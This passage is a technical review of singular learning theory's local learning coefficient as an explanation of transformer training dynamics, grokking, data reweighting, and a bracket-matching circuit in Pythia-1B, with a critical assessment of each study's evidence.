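*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the regression task that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Each sequence contains 16 pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = t \cdot x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ and $t$ each have eight entries. Unlike in the earlier task, $t$ comes from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, called tasks. This gives the network two good ways to estimate $t$ from the earlier pairs in a sequence.

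Ridge regression ignores the list. It fits $t$ to the earlier pairs by least squares, with a small penalty on its size:

$$\hat t = (X^{T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ holds the earlier outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The specialized method uses the list. It averages the $M$ tasks, giving each a weight that depends on how well it explains the earlier pairs:

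$$\hat t = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m t_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

With only two tasks, one pair is usually enough to tell them apart, while ridge needs about eight pairs to determine eight numbers. The specialized method has the lowest possible loss for any finite $M$, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows. Ridge does better on tasks that are not on the list.

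Carroll and colleagues call the specialized method memorization because the network has to store the tasks. Every batch contained new sequences, and the specialized method predicts new data from the training distribution better than ridge does, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Ridge generalizes better only when the tasks change.

Panwar and colleagues had noticed that some transformers approach ridge regression during training and then move away from it. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy trade-off, using training time in place of sample size. They expected three cases.

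| Number of tasks | Loss of the specialized solution, compared with ridge | Its LLC, compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Lower | Straight to the specialized solution |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Ridge first, then the specialized solution |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | Ridge until the end of the run |

They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of many values of $M$, always from the same initial parameters. All three courses occurred. With very few tasks, the network went directly to the specialized solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose again. The rise started later when there were more tasks, at about step 2,600 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128. With 362 or more tasks, the loss stayed at the level of ridge,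 and with 182 or 256 it ended in between.

Since the behaviour was already known, the test of the explanation is whether the losses and LLCs are in the order it requires. Calculating the losses from the two formulas shows that they are. The LLC depends on the architecture, so Carroll and colleagues had to estimate it from trained networks. They used networks trained on few tasks for the specialized solution and on many tasks for ridge. The specialized solution's LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the ridge value at about the point where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which they had not expected. They suggest that the networks may only have approximated the specialized method.

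The two LLCs in this comparison come from networks trained on different data, and $\lambda$ depends on the data. Following the LLC within a single run avoids this problem. For the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the estimate rose sharply around the time the network left ridge, as the explanation requires. For the larger ones, the rise was weaker or absent. Carroll and colleagues point out that in those runs the network left ridge while the LLC was falling in all the networks, which could have hidden a rise.

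The theory also doesn't explain why training still produces the ridge solution when there are many tasks. The specialized solution always has a slightly lower loss, so with enough data the posterior should always concentrate on it. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why training might not reach it, but come to no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to store the tasks, although 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers. It may need more training, although near the threshold the loss on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, long before the end of the run. Some of its weights may have collapsed, making further change difficult. Or SGD may not follow the posterior.

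Another difficulty is that the learning rate increased steadily over the first 50,000 steps, when every departure from ridge began. If SGD acts as a sampler, the rising learning rate raised its temperature, which should have increasingly favoured ridge. The explanation therefore has to rely on the growing number of sequences the network had seen.

A simpler possible explanation is that ridge is faster to learn. In a model by Nguyen and Reddy, which Carroll and colleagues cite, a network learns to use its context sooner than it learns to store answers in its weights. Solutions with a low LLC may often be quick to find, so both explanations would then predict the same order of learning. Distinguishing them would require a case where the solution with the lower LLC takes longer to learn.

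### Grokking

Grokking is one such case. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on modular arithmetic can reach perfect training accuracy while doing badly on the test set, then suddenly generalize after much more training. A typical task is to compute $a + b$ modulo a prime $p$ after seeing the answers for only some of the $p^2$ pairs. The networks reach a memorizing solution before a generalizing one, although the training loss is close to zero at both.

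*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC. To calculate the LLCs exactly, the paper uses a network with one layer of $K$ hidden units, each of which squares its input:

$$f(x) = V\,(W^{T}x)^2$$

The input has $2p$ entries, which encode the two numbers to add, and the output has $p$, so each hidden unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c^2$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so one of these $3p$ directions has no effect. If there are no other redundancies, each unit contributes $(3p-1)/2$ to $\lambda$. This count applies as long as $K(3p-1)$ is smaller than the number of coefficients needed to specify $p$ arbitrary quadratic functions.

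For the memorizing solution, the paper assumes that the input weights stay frozen near their random starting values while the output weights fit the training data. The model is then linear in the output weights, and $\lambda$ is half the rank of that linear problem. The table gives both results, with values for the main experiment ($p = 53$, $K = 1{,}024$).

| Solution | Weights that can vary | $\lambda$ | Value |
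|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Output weights only | Between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$ | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing | All weights | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |

The paper's explanation requires the generalizing solution to have the lower $\lambda$, but these values give it the higher one. The comparison is unfair because it counts all the weights for one solution and only a third for the other. If all the weights can vary, the same generic count applies to both solutions and gives them the same $\lambda$.

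The formula assumes that every hidden unit does something distinct, but the paper allows for a generalizing network that effectively uses only $K_{\text{eff}}$ of them, in which case $\lambda = K_{\text{eff}}(3p-1)/2$. For its $\lambda$ to fall below the upper limit for memorization, the network would have to effectively use at most 343 of its 1,024 units. That is possible, but the paper does not measure $K_{\text{eff}}$, so the formulas alone don't establish which solution is simpler.

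### What an LLC means when a network has memorized

Here too, checkpoints may not be minima of the population loss, which is the average loss over all $p^2$ pairs. A network that has memorized 40% of the pairs and gets most of the others wrong is usually not at a minimum. The grokking paper therefore uses the loss on the fixed training set instead.

This makes mathematical sense if we treat the training pairs as the whole distribution. The memorizing solution can then be a true minimum with a well-defined $\lambda$. If we sample from a tempered posterior and lower the temperature, the probability should increasingly concentrate on the exact fit with the lowest $\lambda$. So we can still use the LLC to predict which solution a Bayesian sampler would draw most often.

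When the LLC is defined on the training loss, it no longer directly measures generalization. $\lambda/n$ is then the expected error on further draws from the same training pairs, whose answers the network has already seen. A low LLC may still accompany good test accuracy, but that link depends on some additional fact about the task.

The training set also limits $\lambda$. In the main experiment it contains about 1,124 pairs, each with 53 outputs, so the loss depends on the parameters only through these roughly 60,000 outputs. Counting independent directions therefore gives a $\lambda$ of at most half that number, about 30,000, for either solution. The formula gives 80,896 because it assumes the data can distinguish any two quadratic functions. If the outputs on the training pairs can all vary independently near both solutions, the two have the same $\lambda$. The generalizing solution has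 a lower $\lambda$ only if some of those outputs cannot vary independently near it.

### The measured curves

The researchers trained the network from 100 random starting points and estimated the LLC throughout, using only the training data. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was memorizing and then fell as validation accuracy improved. At higher learning rates, the peak was lower and the network spent less time memorizing before it generalized.

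The LLC is computed from training data and falls when test accuracy rises, which makes it useful however it is interpreted. Its fall is weaker evidence about degeneracy, because the trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same curve until the network had generalized. After that, the trace rose while the LLC kept falling. Ordinary curvature could therefore account for much of the LLC's fall during the transition. Shrinking weights could lower the curvature in a network that squares its inputs, because the output responds less to a given change in the parameters when the weights are smaller.

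The final LLC also increased linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts. But the number of parameters is $3pK$, so many measures of complexity would also scale this way. The absolute values don't provide a stricter test because they varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings.

Even if the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, this doesn't explain the delay. The leading terms of the free energy would favour that solution from the start, as with the late falls in the LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. Carroll and colleagues note that their explanation, a changing balance between loss and complexity, does not cover transitions like this, in which complexity falls. The grokking paper leaves the timing to be explained by the dynamics of optimization.

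### Circuit efficiency

An earlier explanation of grokking uses the size of the weights instead of degeneracy. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the loss with weight decay:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident in its answers. This requires larger logits (the scores from which it computes probabilities) and usually larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. If a network contains both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

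Grokking then requires three conditions: a generalizing circuit exists, it is more efficient than memorization, and it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits, each with an adjustable strength. Test loss fell after a delay when all three conditions held. It never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables could gain strength at the same speed.

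The theory's most useful idea is a critical dataset size. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every new example, while a generalizing circuit already handles new examples. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on very small datasets and less efficient on large ones. From this, Varma and colleagues derived predictions that they tested on one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113:

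- **Efficiency.** They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorization, and on large datasets to isolate the generalizing circuit. To produce logits of a given size, memorization needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the generalizing circuit did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took networks that had learned the full task and continued training them on a subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to near zero. The change was sharp, and its position did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had predicted.
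- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, they thought that the two circuits might coexist and give middling test accuracy. Of 200 runs, at least six clearly ended this way, including one with 83% accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it.

Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account because Varma and colleagues predicted it before anyone had reported it, then produced it by changing the dataset. The LLC account of grokking has no comparable result. But the experiment doesn't rule out degeneracy as the cause. Memorizing more examples should constrain more directions in parameter space, so a theory based on the LLC could also predict a critical dataset size.

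The two accounts differ more clearly in how they treat weight decay. The efficiency account depends on it, whereas in the free energy formula it acts as a prior and affects only the bounded terms. Yet grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

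Carroll and colleagues trained the regression transformers without weight decay, so adding it would make a good test. Varma and colleagues mention a related case in which transformers lost their in-context learning unless they were trained with weight decay. If weight decay also made the ridge solution persist, without changing which of the two solutions has the lower LLC, this would favour efficiency over degeneracy as the explanation.

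### Changing the data to change the circuit

These studies measure the LLC without controlling it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to use it, along with the related susceptibilities, to decide what a network will learn. Let $\mu$ be a list of posterior averages that describe the network's components, and let $h$ be a list of weights on the training data. For small changes, the matrix of susceptibilities $\chi$ connects the two:

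$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

To find data that would produce a desired change in the network, one inverts this relation:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

If any change in the data achieves the target, the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest one. The singular value decomposition of $\chi$ pairs directions in the data with directions in the network. To move the network along one of its directions, the pseudoinverse reweights the data along the matching direction.

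Baker and colleagues had found such a pair for the induction circuit in their 3-million-parameter transformer. Wang and Murfet calculated the susceptibilities for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps and gave each token a score along this direction. They then trained new models for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text several times. In each run, they multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores, which mostly continue repeated patterns, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They used four random seeds for each multiplier.

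Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the multiplier was 0. When it was 2 or 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated patterns more strongly. Unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The architecture and the text were the same in all four conditions, so the weights on the tokens caused the difference. But this is a weak test of the theory, because if the loss doesn't count predictions of repeated patterns, we would expect the network not to learn a circuit for them, even without susceptibilities. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* had also changed when induction heads formed, by giving repeated patterns extra weight directly. *Patterning* compared its method only with unweighted training. A better comparison would be with a simple rule that gives extra weight to any repeated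 pair of tokens. That rule would need almost no extra computation, whereas calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The intervention also had side effects. With a multiplier of 0, the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat, and all three modified models had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unmodified one. Changing the multiplier also changes the total size of the gradient, which could affect how fast the network learns in general. Wang and Murfet could have checked this by giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens.

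### Two rules for parentheses

The second experiment in *Patterning* is closer to a direct test of selection. A transformer has to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data, which come from earlier work by Li and colleagues, leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not nested, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

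- Nested accepts a sequence only if every parenthesis has a proper partner.
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses.

A network's accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. A network that has learned Nested rejects them and scores near 100%, while one that has learned Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0%. Networks trained on the original data learn different rules in different runs, and most end up with Equal-Count.

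Both rules have zero training loss, so the theory predicts that the posterior favours whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet's aim was to raise the LLC of one rule by changing the training data. To a first approximation, the inverted equation gives each example a weight proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities at the two solutions:

$$dh \propto \chi^{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi^{\text{Nested}}$$

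They estimated these from the three networks that most clearly followed each rule, using 1,024 training examples. The examples with the largest differences had recognizable forms. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and for much of the sequence, the running count of closing parentheses is higher than that of opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence.

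Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each and used them to replace many of the incorrect sequences in the training set. They estimated how the LLCs of existing networks changed on the new data, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" | Raise the LLC of Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
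| More "almost equal" | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Fell for both, but more for Nested | 49.7% |

With the "almost nested" data, the LLC changed as intended and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" data also moved training in the intended direction, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell instead of rising. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The difference between the two LLCs still shifted towards Nested, so the outcome fits the selection principle even though the predicted change in Equal-Count's LLC was wrong.

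Another explanation doesn't involve the LLC. Suppose a running total, kept from left to right, goes up by one at each opening parenthesis and down by one at each closing one. Equal-Count depends only on the final total, while Nested also depends on whether the total ever falls below zero. In an "almost nested" sequence, the total stays at zero or above until the very end, so checking for negative totals helps little and the network has to rely on the final count. "Almost equal" sequences spend a long time below zero but finish close to it, so checking for negative totals works well, while a rough count might miss the imbalance. The first dataset therefore favors counting and the second favors checking for negative totals, which would produce both results.

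The LLC may measure the same thing in another way, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Wang and Murfet kept the architecture fixed and trained enough networks to rule out chance, and in the "almost nested" dataset they also kept the numbers of correct and incorrect sequences the same. But they had no control dataset with the same amount of some other difficult sequence. A good control would use sequences whose counts differ by two but whose susceptibilities are about equal at the two solutions. The two modified datasets also replaced different amounts of data, with two copies of each new sequence in one and four in the other.

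The method also requires knowing the answer in advance. The new training examples don't show which rule is correct, but Wang and Murfet used the omitted sequences to find networks that followed each rule. Someone trying to prevent an unknown form of bad generalization would not have those sequences.

With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 between the two LLCs would change the posterior odds by a factor of 200,000. A Bayesian learner should therefore almost always arrive at the same rule, unless the LLCs are nearly identical or the constant terms cancel the difference. But on the original data, SGD arrived at different rules depending on the random seed and the order of the data. A lower LLC may make a solution more likely under SGD, but by far less than the free energy formula would normally predict.

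## A test against a known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Most of the evidence linking the LLC to particular circuits comes from one two-layer transformer. For larger models, there was no independently identified circuit to compare with, and Urdshals and colleagues used compressibility as a check because nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer. In November 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun identified a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, using interventions alone, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They then measured the loss geometry of each of the model's components at all 154 released training checkpoints and compared it with the circuit.

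### The bracket circuit

The task uses Dyck strings, which are correctly nested sequences of brackets. These have four bracket types and up to 16 levels of nesting. When the next token is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent unclosed bracket. A simple program can find the match with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its last entry at each closing one. Researchers therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity.

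At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket at only 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86.0% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. With path patching, attention patterns and other standard tools, they assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

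1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next few layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read which type of bracket needs closing.
4. One MLP maps that type to the closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction, on average by pushing against the correct answer.

The stack information occupies 24 dimensions of the vectors that these components write. Removing those dimensions from the stage 2 components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop comes from those particular dimensions.

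The circuit is a partial account, since the model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when the researchers kept only the dimensions they had identified. Components' roles also change during training. On a version of the task with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 helped at step 1,000 and hurt at step 32,000. The comparison with geometry nevertheless uses the same 26 components throughout.

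### One map behind both measurements

An ablation changes a component's output, while the LLC concerns changes to its weights. Ji and colleagues connect the two through the map from a component's weights to the model's predictions. Let $u$ be a displacement of one component's weights from their trained values, and let $K(u)$ be the average KL divergence from the trained model's predictions to the altered model's. The target is the trained model's own predictions, so $u = 0$ is an exact minimum of $K$ at every checkpoint. This avoids the usual problem that checkpoints are not minima of the population loss.

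Now let $G(u)$ list the changes in the log-odds of every possible next token at every scored position. Close to $u = 0$, $K(u)$ lies between two constant multiples of $\lVert G(u)\rVert^2$, so the two have the same $\lambda$. Suppose the matrix of first derivatives of $G$ has the same rank $\varrho$ everywhere near the trained weights. Then there are coordinates in which $G$ depends on only $\varrho$ of the variables, and $K$ behaves like a sum of $\varrho$ squares. The low-loss volume shrinks as $\epsilon^{\varrho/2}$, which gives

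$$\lambda = \frac{\varrho}{2}$$

Each independent constraint that the predictions place on the weights adds one half to $\lambda$. The rank of the Fisher matrix at the trained weights equals the number of these constraints, so under this condition the matrix determines $\lambda$.

The constant-rank condition excludes the higher-order degeneracy that makes singular models interesting, and it can fail for a single component even when it holds for the whole network. For example, the loss $(y + x^2)^2$ has a constant rank of one near the origin and $\lambda = 1/2$. A component-level measurement holds the other weights fixed. If we hold $y$ at zero in the same way, the loss becomes $x^4$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4, although the rank at the origin is zero.

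A count of constraints also need not match a component's importance. Suppose the output is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $s\theta$, and the trained value of $\theta$ is 1. Then $\lambda$ is 1/2 for every nonzero $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by $s^2/2$ nats, which can be any positive number. So the exact $\lambda$ gives little reason to expect agreement with ablation. The sizes of the Fisher eigenvalues give a better reason, because they and the ablation effect both grow when later layers respond more strongly to the component's output.

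### Does the LLC add anything to Fisher information?

For the estimate, Ji and colleagues use a Gaussian of standard deviation $r$ around the trained weights, measured relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. The inverse temperature $\tau$ plays the part of $n\beta$ and $1/r^2$ that of $\gamma$, so the cut-off is at a curvature of $1/\tau r^2$. If the loss is quadratic and the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_i$, the estimate is

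$$q = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{2\,(\mu_i + 1/\tau r^2)}$$

When $\tau r^2$ is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues (the Fisher trace), and the steepest directions dominate it. When $\tau r^2$ is large, the estimate is instead half the number of constrained directions, meaning those above the cut-off.

The researchers approximated the full eigenvalue spectrum for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, so they could evaluate this formula at any temperature. This provides the kind of count that Hoogland and colleagues lacked when they compared their LLC curve with the Hessian.

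Whatever the formula misses comes from the loss not being exactly quadratic. Displacements $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely under the Gaussian, so cubic terms cancel on average and the first correction is quartic:

$$q_{\text{actual}} - q_{\text{quadratic}} \approx \tau r^4 B$$

Here $B$ is the average quartic term of the loss. When the weights moved so little that the predictions barely changed, the median correction was only 0.032% of the estimate at $\tau r^2 = 10^4$. For single components of this model, the LLC estimate therefore gives almost no information beyond the Fisher eigenvalues. The quartic part doesn't help to find the circuit either, since the correlation between changes in $B$ and changes in a component's ablation effect was −0.07.

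In the range measured, the number of "constrained directions" depends on where one puts the cut-off. At the final checkpoint, the count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$, and faster beyond that, because the eigenvalues tail off without a gap. The definition of $\lambda$ requires the estimate to level off eventually, but it did not do so in this range. This makes it hard to defend using the count instead of the trace, even if one argues that the theory gives a reason to prefer it.

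The model as a whole could still have higher-order degeneracy. These measurements hold most of the network fixed, so they can miss degeneracy that involves several layers at once, as in the two-weight network $y = w_2w_1x$.

### Where the sampling chains go

Ji and colleagues kept these measurements near the trained weights by setting explicit limits on the altered model. Its predictions could differ from the original's by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence, its cross-entropy by at most 0.1 nats, and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical weight.

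They then checked whether ordinary SGLD chains stay inside. They ran two chains for each of five single components and two for the full model at each of four checkpoints.

| Settings | Final displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending inside | KL from the trained model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pull, $n\beta = 1.77$ | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| Standard, $\gamma = 100$, $n\beta = 636$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
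| Standard, $\gamma = 100$, $n\beta = 636$, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| Very strong pull, $\gamma = 10^6$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

With the weak pull, the full-model chain at the final checkpoint had an average loss of 10.56 on closing brackets, compared with 1.38 for the trained model. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 vocabulary tokens would give 10.83, so the chain was mostly sampling networks that no longer worked. With the standard settings and the smaller step size, the gradient also trained the model on the bracket strings as the chain ran, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations.

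This happens because the loss hardly constrains a large number of the weights. When $\gamma$ is 100, each such weight eventually spreads by about 0.1, several times its typical size, and a single head has about 2.1 million parameters. A $\gamma$ of about 700,000 would keep the chain inside the boundary, but the Gaussian term would then outweigh the loss, and the samples would reflect little besides that term. The adaptive samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend would not necessarily fix this, because a more accurate sampler still draws from the same distribution.

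Other work also suggests that the range partly determines what is being measured. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the estimate for a single trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$ when only the sampler's settings varied. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the range as the spatial scale of the measurement and warns that when it is very small, the pull towards the starting point and the local slope dominate the result.

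This casts doubt on earlier estimates in large models but does not refute them. Urdshals and colleagues used $\gamma = 300$ for the largest Pythia model, which would let an unconstrained weight spread by about 0.06 in a long enough chain, more than the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. But their chains had only 100 steps, used a different sampler and ran on ordinary text. Ji and colleagues did not repeat those runs or test the small transformers in which Hoogland and colleagues found developmental stages. Recording how far the predictions move along each chain would show whether those estimates have the same problem.

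An SGLD chain that moves too far from its starting point can still measure something about the network. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's internal vectors to predict the distance to the last bracket still open. As the model learned this feature, the long-range SGLD estimates rose and fell with the probe's score, with a median correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. None of the local measurements tracked the score as closely. However, changes in the long-range estimates and the score from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the two share a slow trend but little of their timing. The theorems about $\lambda$ also don't justify interpreting such an estimate as a measure of degeneracy.

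### Ranking the components

Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each component at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that can reject bad steps. They then compared the ranking of components by LLC with their ranking by the effect of setting each component's output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64 over all 144 components. It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the agreement does not come only from MLPs being larger and more important than heads.

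This result supports the LLC less than it appears to. The settings were $r = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, so $\tau r^2$ was only 10, and the estimate was nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The experiment shows that the Fisher trace predicts ablation effects fairly well, which would be true whether or not singular learning theory applied.

The result also depends on how one scales the weights. When the researchers gave every weight the same absolute range instead of a range relative to its matrix, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86. The true $\lambda$ does not change under such a rescaling, which is one of its main advantages over curvature, but the estimate does change at these settings.

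On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and to −0.18 among heads. The correlation was 0.56 with the absolute range, so some of the fall depends on the scaling too. The test had only 177 scored positions, and nobody had identified the circuit for natural text. Removing the stack dimensions still lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model uses the same mechanism, though other components may contribute more than they do on artificial strings.

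### Dead salmon and shared trends

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research produces similar false positives and that researchers should compare their findings with what the same method returns when the mechanism is absent.

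In one of its experiments, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance from every layer of BERT, an early language model. But the probes did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of the model with random weights. The words themselves carry information about sentiment, and a network with random weights preserves some of it.

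In the bracket study, a probe could read the nesting depth from Pythia-1B's second layer before any training, with an $R^2$ of 0.864 on strings with two bracket types. Finding depth in the trained model would therefore not be evidence that training produced it. The distance to the last open bracket is a better feature to follow, because its $R^2$ rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training.

The study's main result is a correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its ablation effect, but most of this agreement reflects changes that the whole model goes through together. Between adjacent checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model, the correlation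 was 0.50. When they used the curve of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. Some of the agreement is specific to the component, since 82% of components matched their own ablation curve better than they typically matched another component's.

The table shows three measurements, all calculated from changes between adjacent checkpoints.

| Measurement | All components, own ablation curve | Circuit components | Other components | All components, model's median curve |
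|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions ($\tau r^2 = 10^6$) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The count is the closest of the three to $\lambda$, and it is much more specific to each component than the trace. Yet it barely tracks which components belong to the circuit. The same contrast appears among heads alone and among MLPs alone. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the loss already constrains. This increases the trace but not the count, as in the Gaussian example with $s$. If they are right, a count of constraints could help show when a component takes on a new function, but it would miss much of the growth of a circuit that has already formed.

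The gain Fisher does best by far, but it is close to being an ablation. It measures how quickly the predictions change when one scales a component's output slightly up or down, and an ablation scales that output all the way to zero. After controlling for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace has almost no remaining association with ablation. The gain Fisher is a useful measure of importance because it requires no choice of replacement value, but its success isn't evidence for the LLC.

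A component's geometry may also change because of weight changes elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from the weights of two nearby checkpoints to find out which weights had changed the Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35% and later layers for 44%. Late in training, the trace rose because the inputs to the components changed, while changes in the components' own weights tended to lower it. A change in a refined LLC is therefore weak evidence that the component itself is learning.

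### Redundant heads and interacting pairs

The eight heads in the first layer partly do the same job. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

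In theory, a joint LLC could reveal such redundancy. For example, the function $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$ outputs 1 when both weights are trained to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. The squared error is the product of the weights' squared displacements from 1, so $\lambda = 0$ for each weight alone but $\lambda = 1/2$ for the pair.

At the final checkpoint, the joint estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. For a quadratic loss, the joint estimate cannot exceed that sum, and at a small $\tau r^2$ it must be close to the sum because the Fisher trace of a group equals the sum of its members' traces. These settings therefore could not reveal the kind of redundancy in the example. Between steps 32,000 and 143,000, the joint estimate rose from 1.80 to 3.90, while the effect of removing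 all eight heads fell from 2.80 to 1.56.

Ji and colleagues also measured how much the response to scaling two components' outputs together differs from anything the two separate responses could produce, and compared this with the extra effect of ablating both. Across training, the median correlation between the two measures, after adjusting for Fisher information, was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs in the circuit on three fresh sets of strings. It was about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference is small but recurs, so second derivatives of the predictions seem to carry some information about how components work together. However, they need not affect $\lambda$. In one of the paper's worked examples, the interaction can have any strength while $\lambda$ stays at 1.

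### How far the result reaches

The study covers one synthetic task and a single training run of one model. A second batch of strings gave almost the same Fisher traces, so the choice of strings matters little. Pythia-1B learns bracket matching gradually and incompletely, so the experiment doesn't test whether the LLC can detect an abrupt transition.

A poor match could also result from a problem with the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two nodes each copy the input and the output is on if either node is on. A circuit with the first node, the second or both reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so removing everything outside the circuit cannot distinguish between the three. Setting each node separately to on or off identifies the full circuit. In a model with eight partly redundant heads, the 26 components may likewise be one of several adequate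 descriptions.

The correlation of 0.64 at the final checkpoint would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation for the untrained network, the first of the 154 checkpoints. Even with random weights, some components affect the output more than others because of their size and position, which should influence both the Fisher trace and the ablation effect. If the correlation were already high at step 0, much of the agreement between the two measures would come from the architecture rather than the bracket circuit.

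## How much of generalization the theory explains

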